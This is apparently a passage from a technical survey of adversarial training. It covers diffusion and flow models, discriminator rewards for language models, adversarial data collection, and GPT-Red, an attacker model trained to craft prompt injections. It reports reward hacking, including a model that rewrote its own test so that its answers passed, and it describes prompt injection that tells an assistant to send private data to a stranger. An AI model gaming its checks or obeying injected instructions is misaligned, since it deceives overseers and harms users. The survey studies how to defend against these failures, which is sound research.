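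Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, apply this to video. They start from a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and proceed in three stages:

1. They train a copy to imitate the original's many steps in one. Its outputs are blurry, but when they skipped this stage, adversarial training collapsed.
2. They turn a second copy of the original into a discriminator by adding layers that output a score.
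3. They train the two against each other, first on images and then on videos. The discriminator compares the generator's outputs with real data, so the original model's quality is not a ceiling.

R1 requires the gradient of a gradient, which the software for training such large networks didn't support. Lin and colleagues approximated it by adding slight noise to each real example and penalising the resulting change in the discriminator's score. The steeper the discriminator, the more the noise changes its score and the larger the penalty. They found this penalty critical for preventing collapse.

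The adversarial stage took only 350 generator updates on images and 300 on videos, the latter on 1,024 H100 processors. Image training stopped at 350 updates because quality then began to decline. The finished model generates two seconds of 1280 × 720 video at 24 frames per second in a single step. This takes two seconds on one H100, not counting the time to convert the model's compressed output into pixels. In the reported user studies, its single images were comparable in overall quality to those of the best one-step generators.

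### Giving the generator a fixed target

A discriminator checks whether the generated images look real as a group, but not which random input produces which image. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaving this pairing open destabilises training, because the generator can keep drifting from one valid pairing to another. The paper adds a transport loss, which penalises the squared distance between each random input and the image made from it.

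Suppose the random inputs are −1 and 1 and the real data are −2 and 2. Sending −1 to −2 and 1 to 2 gives a transport loss of 1 per example, while the crossed assignment gives 9. A discriminator alone would accept either assignment. The transport loss also penalizes any change the generator makes to its input, so the weight on this loss has to fall during training. With a constant weight, a small model's FID was 29.4 after 100 passes through the data, compared with 8.5 when the weight fell. Without the transport loss, training diverged at every penalty strength tested.

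The table gives ImageNet results at 256 × 256 pixels from the paper's 2026 revision. Guidance is an extra signal that pushes images towards clearer examples of their class, but usually makes them less varied.

| Model | Network evaluations per image | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, a many-step model | 250 (500 with guidance) | 8.30 | 2.06 |
| AlphaFlow, trained without a discriminator | 1 | – | 2.81 |
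| StyleGAN-XL, a GAN | 1 | – | 2.30 |
| Adversarial flow model | 1 | 3.98 | 2.38 |
| Adversarial flow model | 2 | 2.36 | 2.11 |
| Adversarial flow model, 112 layers | 1 | – | 1.94 |

Without guidance, the adversarial flow model using one step beats SiT using 250, but SiT beats the standard one-step version when guidance is used. A newer many-step model that also learns its own image compression scored 1.69 without guidance and 1.12 with it, so the adversarial model's main advantage is speed. The adversarial model needed 1.88 times as much training computation as AlphaFlow. The transport loss also doesn't eliminate vanishing gradients. Lin and colleagues still used gradient penalties and augmentation, and when training stalled they reloaded an earlier, weaker version of the discriminator.

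*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve many-step models without reducing the number of steps. These models, called flow-matching models, predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should change to become a clean one. They normally train on the squared error of that prediction, which penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not they make the image look unnatural.

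The new method replaces the squared error with a discriminator that assigns a number to every noisy image. The discriminator learns to make this number change at a rate of 1 along real velocities and −1 along the model's predictions, while the model learns to bring its own rate up to 1. The researchers found that this version did not need gradient penalties. They applied it to two finished models for 10 passes through the data and, for comparison, continued the ordinary training for just as long.

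| Model | Original FID | More ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT, no guidance | 8.26 | 8.64 | 3.63 |
| JiT, no guidance | 7.17 | 9.30 | 3.57 |
| SiT, best guidance | 2.06 | – | 1.53 |
| JiT, best guidance | 1.86 | – | 1.80 |

The comparison runs rule out extra training time as the cause of the gains seen without guidance. With guidance, JiT hardly improved. In text-to-image generation, the GenEval score rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

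### What to monitor

The discriminator's loss depends on the quality of both networks, so the loss alone can't measure the generator's progress. In the parallel-lines example, a perfect discriminator has a loss of zero whether the lines are 10 units apart or 0.01. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for every image has the same loss whether the generator is perfect or the discriminator has learned nothing.

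A Wasserstein critic's loss is more informative than a standard discriminator's. Arjovsky and colleagues found that it fell as the generated images improved. But it measures the distance between the real and generated distributions only up to an unknown scaling factor that depends on the critic's design, so engineers can't use it to compare runs with different critics.

Engineers need measurements that don't depend on the current discriminator. They can generate images from the same random inputs at regular intervals to spot collapse and cycling. They can also track recall alongside FID, because FID alone doesn't separate poor quality from missing variety. They can catch problems in the discriminator early by comparing its scores on training and held-out real images, and the size of its gradient on real and generated images.

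Evaluating a running average of the generator's parameters also helps. If the parameters circle an equilibrium, as in the *xy* game with alternating updates, their average lies near it. Lin and colleagues report that in adversarial flow models the averaged generator consistently performed much better than the latest one.

FID also has weaknesses. It relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that a discriminator built on such a classifier can lower FID without making images look better to people. StyleGAN-XL uses such a discriminator, so its FID of 2.30 may overstate the quality of its images. Many studies, including the one on adversarial flow models, also compute FID against the training images, so a generator that copied them would score very well. Comparing generated images with their nearest training images can reveal such copying.

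## Using a discriminator as a reward for language models

A discriminator can also help train a language model, but gradients can't flow back to the model through text as they can through the pixels of an image. Researchers instead use the discriminator's output as a reward. In recent experiments, which usually also included a separate check of correctness, this has made answers more human-like and reduced reward hacking.

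### Why text blocks the gradient

An image generator's pixels change smoothly as its parameters change, but a language model's words don't. A language model computes a probability for every next token and samples one. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, and samples "cat", a small update might raise the probability of "cat" to 0.61, but the sampled word is still "cat", so the discriminator's score stays the same. The output also can't move gradually from "cat" towards "dog", because there are no words in between.

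Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids the problem. They designed it to train agents to copy an expert. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's, and the agent is rewarded for behavior that the discriminator attributes to the expert. If *D* is the discriminator's probability that the behavior is the expert's, a common reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is 0.11 when *D* is 0.1 and 2.30 when *D* is 0.9. The policy gradient needs only the reward's value, so the agent's actions can be discrete.

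The same method works for text, with people or a stronger model as the expert. But the signal is much less detailed than in a GAN, because the language model receives one number for a whole answer, and training has to compare several attempts to find which was better.

### Correctness times the discriminator's probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator for tasks in which an automatic check measures only part of what people want. A bug fix can pass every test and still be of little use to a programmer who no longer recognises the code. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), gives an answer *y* the reward

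$$R(y) = C(y) \cdot D(y)$$

*C* is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. *D* is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is one of the demonstrations, which are usually human-written. The model then learns by GRPO, which here weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average. For four attempts at one bug, the numbers might be:

| Attempt | Passes the tests | *D* | Reward | Weight in the update |
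|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.475 |
| Complete rewrite | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| Small edit | No | 0.9 | 0 | −0.225 |
| Complete rewrite | No | 0.1 | 0 | −0.225 |

With the tests alone, both working fixes would have a weight of +0.5. With VARL, the update makes the working rewrite slightly less likely.

Because the probability is never negative, using it as the second factor ensures that a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one. If the factor were the discriminator's raw score, log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), the working rewrite would earn −1.39, so the model would do better to fail the tests and get 0.

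The discriminator also discourages the model from giving the same kind of answer every time because, as in the earlier example with cats and dogs, it assigns a low probability to any kind of answer the model gives too often. The model gets the highest average reward by matching the mix of answers that humans give.

Training combines several precautions against an unstable contest:

1. For the first 20 steps, only the discriminator trains, so the model's first rewards come from a discriminator that has already learned something.
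2. The model then writes 8 answers to each of 128 prompts per step, and learns from the rewards.
3. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of demonstrations and model answers, using only model answers that passed the check. Wrong answers earn nothing whatever their style, and including them would let the discriminator succeed by spotting obvious errors.
4. Half of these model answers are recent, and the other half are a random sample of all earlier ones that passed. This replay of old samples keeps the discriminator from forgetting tricks that the model used before.
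5. When the discriminator classifies more than 80% of the latest batch correctly, its updates pause until the model catches up.

### Three tests of VARL

Damani and colleagues compared VARL with training on the check alone, imitation of the demonstrations, and training on the discriminator's reward alone.

| Task and measure | Improvement with VARL | Check alone | Imitation alone | Discriminator alone |
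|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, programs that pass all tests | 50% to 65% | Similar accuracy, large rewrites | Small edits, little improvement | Small edits, no improvement |
| Stories, wins against a human story | 2% to 22% | Slightly more wins, narrow style | Fewer wins than before | Human-like style, slight improvement |
| Arithmetic with a flawed checker, true accuracy | 20% to 60% | Cheating takes over | Little improvement | Little cheating, little improvement |

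The bug-fixing model learned from 22,000 faulty competition programs paired with human fixes. It was prompted to correct the code without rewriting everything, but the version trained on tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch. VARL's edits were close in size to the human ones.

No automatic check can establish that a story is good, so the second task used a language model to compare each story with a human one. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. The version trained only on the first model's verdicts won slightly more often than VARL, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL stayed closer to the human range of styles, though it still lost 78% of the comparisons.

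The third task tested reward hacking. The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return two files, one with its solution and one with the test. The training reward came from running the returned test, so the model could pass by rewriting the test instead of solving the problem. It quickly learned to do this when the test result was its only reward.

A common remedy for reward hacking is a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original probabilities. In this case, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tested, compared with 1% for VARL. The penalty compares probabilities token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens of an honest one, whereas the discriminator scores the whole answer. With VARL, cheating rose around step 30 but soon fell back, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise cheating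 once it became common.

Multiplying the two parts of the reward was important in this task. Suppose the discriminator gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.02, and the other part of the reward is 1. Adding the two parts would give the answer a reward of 1.02, more than an honest failure could earn, while multiplying them gives it 0.02.

The result depends partly on how Damani and colleagues set up the task. The demonstrations came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them contained cheating. The model being trained had already learned from these demonstrations before VARL began. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) saw little cheating in their own version of the task and point to this difference in setup.

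The 1% rate is also lower than the theory predicts. If cheating is less common among the model's passing answers than among the demonstrations, an optimal discriminator should treat cheating as evidence that an answer is a demonstration, and reward it. Either the discriminator was far from optimal or the model's way of cheating looked different from o4-mini's.

### Whether a discriminator can teach correctness

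In the bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator alone taught the model to make small edits but not to fix more bugs. Damani and colleagues explain that the size of an edit is visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is implicit. To reward correct fixes, the discriminator would have to detect whether each program runs properly.

Bou and colleagues found that a more capable discriminator can do this for some tasks. In their method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), a language model called the judge estimates the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers, and that probability is the only reward. The references contain no reasoning, and the judge does not receive the generator's reasoning.

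They tested RAL on four-digit multiplication, the arithmetic task with editable tests, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text code for its structure. Each task had a checker, but RAL didn't train on it. The table gives accuracy in percent and the judge's size in billions of parameters.

| Training | Multiplication | Arithmetic with editable tests | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
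| Imitation of the references | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Checker alone | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Checker times judge, as in VARL | 92.5 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 (0.6) | 71.8 (1.7) | 77.3 (8) |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 (4) | 87.8 (32) | 81.6 (32) |

With a larger judge, RAL matched the checker on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. One likely reason it won on the third is that the checker gives no signal when every attempt at a problem fails, while the judge may still score some wrong answers higher than others. In the first two tasks, the larger judges' scores rose as answers came closer to the target.

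These comparisons favor RAL because it trained for longer than the methods that used a checker, and because each figure is the best accuracy reached during training. Identifying that best result requires a checker, which RAL is supposed to do without. On chemical formulas, plain imitation beat every other method.

RAL's tasks also suit a judge. A multiplication problem has only one right answer, so once the generated answers have the right format, the judge can distinguish them from the references only by finding wrong digits. In bug fixing, however, many fixes can repair the same program, and a judge can distinguish most of them from the human-written one without checking whether they work. RAL's success with numbers and formulas therefore doesn't show that a large judge would have succeeded at bug fixing.

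### A teacher, a musician and a critic

Other researchers have used the same approach when the expert is a stronger model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat without access to its probabilities, using only the text of its answers. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, with a loss of the same form as the relativistic GAN loss. The student then learns to raise the score of its own answers.

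GPT-4o graded answers to 500 held-out chat prompts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after imitation training and 52.1 after training with the discriminator, while the teacher scored 51.7. On a different set of instructions, imitation lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2, while training with the discriminator raised it to 50.4. The student trained by imitation shared more short phrases with the teacher than the student trained with the discriminator but got lower grades, which suggests it copied the teacher's wording more than the quality of its answers.

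Warming up both the student and the discriminator improved the results. For a 7-billion-parameter student, the score on the chat prompts fell from 50.8 to 49.7 without the student's warm-up and to 49.0 without the discriminator's, which is slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary imitation.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to play chords along with a live melody. With a reward for harmony alone, the model repeated a few safe chords. The paper adds GAIL's reward, from a discriminator whose only input is the chords. The discriminator can detect a dull progression but not whether the chords fit the melody, so the model needs both rewards. After the warm-up, the discriminator is updated only when the average reward it has recently given the model exceeds 1.0, which corresponds to a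 probability of about 0.63 that the chords are real.

In simulations, removing the discriminator's reward made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians played with the full system and with an earlier one trained without a discriminator. They rated the full system significantly higher for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The two systems also differed in training data and in a term that encourages variety, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

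An adversary can also choose what to check instead of comparing answers with references. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one requirement that an answer probably violates, such as a factual claim that may be false or an input that may crash a program. An outside validator then tests that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If the answer passes, or the requirement is invalid, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0. This is the minimax problem of adversarial training, except that the adversary searches over requirements instead of pixel changes.

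The critic reduces the number of checks needed. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained with RLAC wrote eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of the facts it stated were correct, and RLAC used 76,800 checks. A method that verified every fact reached 86.7% with 438,949 checks. On programming benchmarks, RLAC averaged 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests, although it used 9% as many problems.

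RLAC still depends on its validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, below the 61.9% of the untrained 4-billion-parameter model used in that test.

### Fixed and retrained reward models

An ordinary reward model learns from a collection of examples and then stays fixed while the language model trains against it. As the language model changes, it produces answers unlike any in that collection. The reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores, and training makes those answers more common. The language model is in effect searching for adversarial examples, and the fixed reward model can't learn from them.

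A retrained discriminator receives these answers as new examples of generated text. If long answers score too well, length soon stops earning a reward. Three studies compared fixed and retrained versions:

| Study | Fixed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, imitation of a teacher | Answers of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps | No sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps |
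| Bou and colleagues, scientific abstracts | 125 of 128 abstracts on microplastics and oysters | Nearly all biomedical, as in the references, and still varied |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues, programming | Share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% | Share stayed above 39% |

The comparison by Ye and colleagues is the cleanest, because both discriminators scored answers in the same way. In the study of abstracts, the fixed judge was a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 that gave only a right-or-wrong reward, while the retrained judge was a Qwen model that gave probabilities, so some of the difference may come from the choice of judge rather than from retraining.

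RLAC's biography results show that a fixed critic can look better than a retrained one when only the percentage of correct facts is measured. With the fixed critic, 82.5% of the 4-billion-parameter model's facts were correct, compared with 81.7% with the retrained critic. But the model reached that figure by stating fewer facts, and its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the retrained critic and 19.6 before training.

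Retraining the discriminator doesn't rule out reward hacking, as Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say of their own discriminator in *GLARE*. A new trick can earn a high reward until the discriminator has seen enough examples of it, as cheating briefly did in VARL. *GLARE* trained a model to continue transcripts of real meetings. Human evaluators preferred its continuations to those of ordinary imitation, with average win rates of 0.70 and 0.55 for human-likeness, but the real continuations did best.

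### A second test on images

Reward models for images have similar weaknesses. PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between pairs of images, tends to favor oversaturated colors. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *The Image as Its Own Reward* that training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 on a fixed PickScore reward made its images look worse to people in some respects.

Adv-GRPO compares PickScore's average score for generated images with its average for a set of good reference images. When the generated images score higher, a sign of possible reward hacking, the method trains PickScore as a discriminator to distinguish the two sets. The generator learns from the resulting scores by GRPO. It could in principle use a pixel gradient instead, but using rewards makes the experiment comparable to those with text.

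Adv-GRPO won 70.0% of human comparisons against training on a fixed PickScore. (The abstract gives this figure for image quality, and the introduction for aesthetics.) A second version, which replaced PickScore with a discriminator built on the general-purpose vision model DINO, won 72.4% of comparisons with the original generator on aesthetics.

The reference images complicate the result. They came from Qwen-Image, a different generator, so Adv-GRPO had access to good examples that the fixed-reward method lacked. One of the paper's experiments suggests these examples matter. When the reward measured whether text in an image was legible, there was no reward model to retrain, so Mao and colleagues added a reward for similarity to a reference image. Even without an adversary, that version won 85.3% of comparisons on aesthetics. Giving both the fixed and the retrained PickScore the same similarity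 reward would show how much the retraining adds.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, show that 500 reference images may be enough. They trained a reward model to separate these chosen images from a generator's outputs, used its scores to improve the generator, and could then repeat both steps. The results were comparable to or better than those of a method trained on a million human preferences. However, one measure was similarity to the collection the 500 images came from, which favors their method.

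### What can go wrong with a retrained discriminator

A discriminator can separate the two sets of answers by any difference between them, including trivial ones. When VARL's discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The model changed the length of its stories in response, the discriminator adjusted, and the length swung back and forth. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training more stable and raised the reward. But the model can then learn from the discriminator only what the descriptions mention, so the engineer has to decide in advance which qualities matter.

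Bou and colleagues are more optimistic about superficial cues, arguing that once the generator matches the references' length and format, the judge has to find deeper differences. Larger judges gave better results in their experiments, but Huang and colleagues chose a discriminator less than half the size of their generator so that it wouldn't beat the generator too early. Pausing the discriminator's updates, as RAL and VARL do, may make a large discriminator useful without letting it become too strong, but nobody has compared pausing with using a smaller discriminator on the same task.

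Retraining the judge also changes the reward during training. The same answer can score 0.8 at one point and 0.3 later, so the reward, like a GAN's loss, can't measure progress on its own. In RAL's hardest task, writing abstracts for medical research grants from their titles, the judge's accuracy repeatedly fell and recovered. Bou and colleagues used replay there and computed the rewards with a running average of the judge's parameters, which makes the rewards change more slowly, but performance still fluctuated.

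The references limit what a model can learn from a discriminator. If the model writes a clearer explanation than any person in the demonstrations, the discriminator can use that clarity to tell that a model wrote it, and the reward falls. VARL's correctness check protects only the qualities it measures. The discriminator can also reward faults that are common in the references, such as clichés in stories or cheating in code.

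The grant abstracts show a related problem. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract beside one from RAL mistook the real one for the generated one 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The rate was 44% for the same generator before training, and between 21% and 37% for three leading commercial models. As training went on, the abstracts increasingly justified their hypotheses with preliminary findings, as real applications do. But the generator was given only each grant's title, so it had to make up the findings. The judge could not check them and could reward only how plausible they looked. Bou and colleagues suggest giving both models the real results in future.

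## Training language models on failures found by people and attacker models

An adversary can also write prompts to make a language model fail, rather than judge its answers as a discriminator does. Developers then train the model on the prompts that caused failures, paired with correct responses. Crowdworkers wrote the prompts in the early studies, and OpenAI now also trains language models to write them. Both approaches have made models better at handling the kind of prompt the adversary writes, but the evidence that they help with other prompts is mixed.

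### From a failure to a training example

Training on such prompts follows the same cycle as training on perturbed images, but takes more work between finding the inputs and updating the model. Developers have to define what counts as a failure, discard invalid prompts and determine the right response to each remaining one. They then mix these examples with ordinary training data, retrain the model and search for failures again.

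The definition of a failure matters because the adversary will look for anything that satisfies it. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer a question by copying words from a passage. They counted an answer as a failure if its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was below 40%. If the correct answer is "16 March 2004", the incomplete answer "2004" scores 50% and doesn't count as a failure.

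Their results also show why training should include ordinary data. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on 11,300 questions that had fooled an earlier copy of it. It then answered only 34.5% of ordinary test questions exactly right, compared with 66.1% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. When they combined the fooling questions with 23,100 ordinary ones, the score was 72.2%, close to the 73.3% BERT reached with those ordinary questions alone.

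### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves the question open. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write statements that a model would misjudge. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit the label. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer who was asked for a false statement claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model marked the claim as true.

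Writers saw the model's probabilities after every attempt. They could try up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones. Two other people checked each statement that had fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on everything collected so far. The first target was BERT, and the later ones were copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model. The program switched between copies at random so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

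Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of all statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which added harder material such as news and fiction. Some of the improvement probably came from switching from BERT to RoBERTa.

To test the data more fairly, Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with adversarial examples, keeping the total size the same. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. SNLI and MNLI are ordinary NLI datasets.

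| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary and adversarial | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

Training on the adversarial examples greatly improved accuracy on the adversarial tests and barely changed it on the ordinary ones. In the last two rounds, the model trained on ordinary data scored below the 33% expected from guessing, because those tests contain only statements that had fooled a RoBERTa model.

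The gains in the later rounds may also reflect the writers' habits more than better reasoning. Nie and colleagues trained another RoBERTa model on all the data but hid the passages, so it had only the wording of each statement to go on. It scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, close to the 48.9% and 44.4% of a model that could read the passages. They take the small difference as a sign of how difficult the tests are, but a model trained without passages on ordinary data scored only 29.4% and 32.2%, so the model trained on all the data must have learned some cues in the wording from the adversarial examples.

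### A randomized comparison

The ordinary examples in Adversarial NLI came from older datasets, which had different writers and texts. Kaushik and colleagues removed these differences by randomly assigning writers to three groups and giving every group the same Wikipedia passages. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. All writers wrote five questions about each passage and received the same base pay of $0.75. Those in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The study involved 984 workers and took seven months.

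For each passage, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They built three training sets with that number of questions per passage. The first contained those questions, the second a random selection of questions from the group trying to fool BERT, and the third a random selection from the group that worked without a model. The table gives the percentage of exact answers by RoBERTa models trained on each set.

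| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP, collected adversarially | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ, on biomedicine | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial data helped on the two test sets whose writers had also tried to fool a model, but did worse than ordinary questions on the other four. The pattern was stronger when BERT was the model being trained. Training on ordinary questions then gave significantly better results on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

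Questions that fooled BERT were also usually less useful for training than randomly chosen adversarial questions, which counts against the idea that a model learns most from its own failures. One possible reason is that the failures were a skewed sample. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about other things, and a model trained on the questions that fooled BERT gets little practice with dates. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT.

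Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of questions with wrong recorded answers. Suppose 5% of 1,000 questions have a wrong recorded answer, and the model is marked wrong on all 50. If it also fails 20% of the 950 sound questions, which is 190, then bad questions make up 50 of the 240 failures, or 21%. Kaushik and colleagues discarded all the work of any writer with too many errors, but they had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions, so some bad ones could have remained.

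### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Adversarial data may need more than one round of collection to show its benefit. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of collection on a simpler NLI task, in which a statement either follows from the passage or doesn't. They used only ten passages to keep the cost manageable. One group of workers wrote statements without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round.

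At least three other workers labeled each statement without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labeled it, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed. Writers earned a bonus only if their statement fooled the model and passed this check.

Eight NLI researchers then wrote 1,000 test statements about the same passages without trying to fool a model. After each of the first four rounds, training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the retrained model was the most accurate, at 84.4%, and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The advantage carried over to ALBERT, a different model, which reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with data written against the retrained one.

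Wallace and colleagues attribute the early disadvantage to the difficulty of learning from a small set of hard, varied statements. Ordinary statements are easy to learn from but soon become repetitive. As the retrained model improved, writers fooled it less often and used more complex sentences. Their statements contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in an equally large set of ordinary ones. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect, but the researchers still judged a small number of them a better use of money than a large number of ordinary ones.

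These results conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they seem to. The 20-round study tested models on new statements about the passages they had trained on, while Kaushik and colleagues tested theirs on datasets with other texts and kinds of question. Wallace and colleagues also tested their models on two outside NLI datasets, including part of MNLI, and all three kinds of training data gave similar accuracy. So neither study found that adversarial data generally helps on unfamiliar ordinary material.

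The studies also differed in their tasks, the number of rounds and how thoroughly the data was checked, so it isn't clear which difference produced the better result within the ten passages. An experiment could separate these causes by running 20 rounds of question answering with full checking, then repeating the tests on the 12 outside datasets.

A later study, *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization* (2023), suggests that the proportion of hard examples matters. It varied the contents of fixed-size training sets on three language tasks and found that a moderate share of adversarial examples could improve BERT significantly. But these examples appear to be contrasting pairs that reveal which word determines the label, so the study is only indirect evidence about writing questions to fool a model.

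### A model trained to find another model's mistakes

People write slowly, and a language model can produce thousands of prompts at little cost. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, describe ReverseGen, a method in which one language model, the proposer, learns to write prompts on which another, the target, fails:

1. The proposer learns the format of a task from a small set of sample prompts, and then writes new ones.
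2. A program removes near-duplicates. For tasks with right answers, the larger model GPT-4o mini removes invalid questions and answers the rest.
3. The target responds to each prompt. A safety classifier, a measure of uncertainty or a comparison with GPT-4o mini's answer determines whether it failed.
4. The proposer trains by direct preference optimization to favor prompts that caused a failure over ones that didn't. Steps 2 to 4 can then repeat.
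5. The target trains on the resulting prompts with suitable responses.

The third column of the table shows the effect of training on prompts from a proposer that had learned only the task format. It separates the benefit of seeking failures from the benefit of more data.

| Measure | Before training | Prompts written without seeking failures | ReverseGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, average of three tests (lower is better) | 10.94% | 2.17% | 0.66% |
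| Calibration score after 10,000 questions | – | 0.729 | 0.763 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.89% | 81.44% | 80.93% |
| GSM-Plus, an adversarial version of GSM8K | 58.78% | 59.00% | 59.31% |

In the safety test, training on any generated prompts produced most of the improvement, and seeking failures reduced the remaining harmful responses by about two thirds. In mathematics, seeking failures slightly raised the score on the adversarial test and lowered it on the ordinary one. The differences are small, but they resemble the results when people collect adversarial data.

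The calibration score measures whether the target is more confident when it is right. The paper reports an 8.84% improvement over training on human-written questions, but this result compares 10,000 generated questions with 2,448 human ones. With 2,448 of each, the scores were 0.703 and 0.701, so the main advantage was being able to generate more questions. The comparison in the table is a fairer test of whether seeking failures helps, because both sets contain 10,000 generated questions.

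A proposer has an incentive to write impossible questions, just as the maze builder in PAIRED had an incentive to build impossible mazes before its reward depended on regret. ReverseGen guards against this with the check by GPT-4o mini and by including the option "None" in its multiple-choice questions in case no other answer is right. These safeguards depend on GPT-4o mini's ability. If it answers a mathematics question incorrectly, a correct answer from the target counts as a failure, and the target then trains on GPT-4o mini's mistake.

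### GPT-Red and its defenders

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained at a much larger scale, using about as much computation as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads during a task. For example, an assistant summarising a web page might find an instruction on the page to send private data to a stranger. The assistant should ignore the instruction and finish the summary.

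GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks, called defenders, train at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program selects a defender, a task, and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal. It can test several drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack.
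3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The program inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Both models update on their rewards.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared this method with training defenders against attackers that never learned. Self-play made the defenders robust fastest and gave the best final result. The attacker succeeded more often when it discovered a new strategy, then less often once the defender learned to resist that strategy.

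OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red alongside the model's ordinary tasks. The researchers trained it on the less successful half of a set of attacks and tested it on the more successful half. They also withheld some datasets and all the agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. In these tests, the share of attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50%, and reached 89% in the best case.

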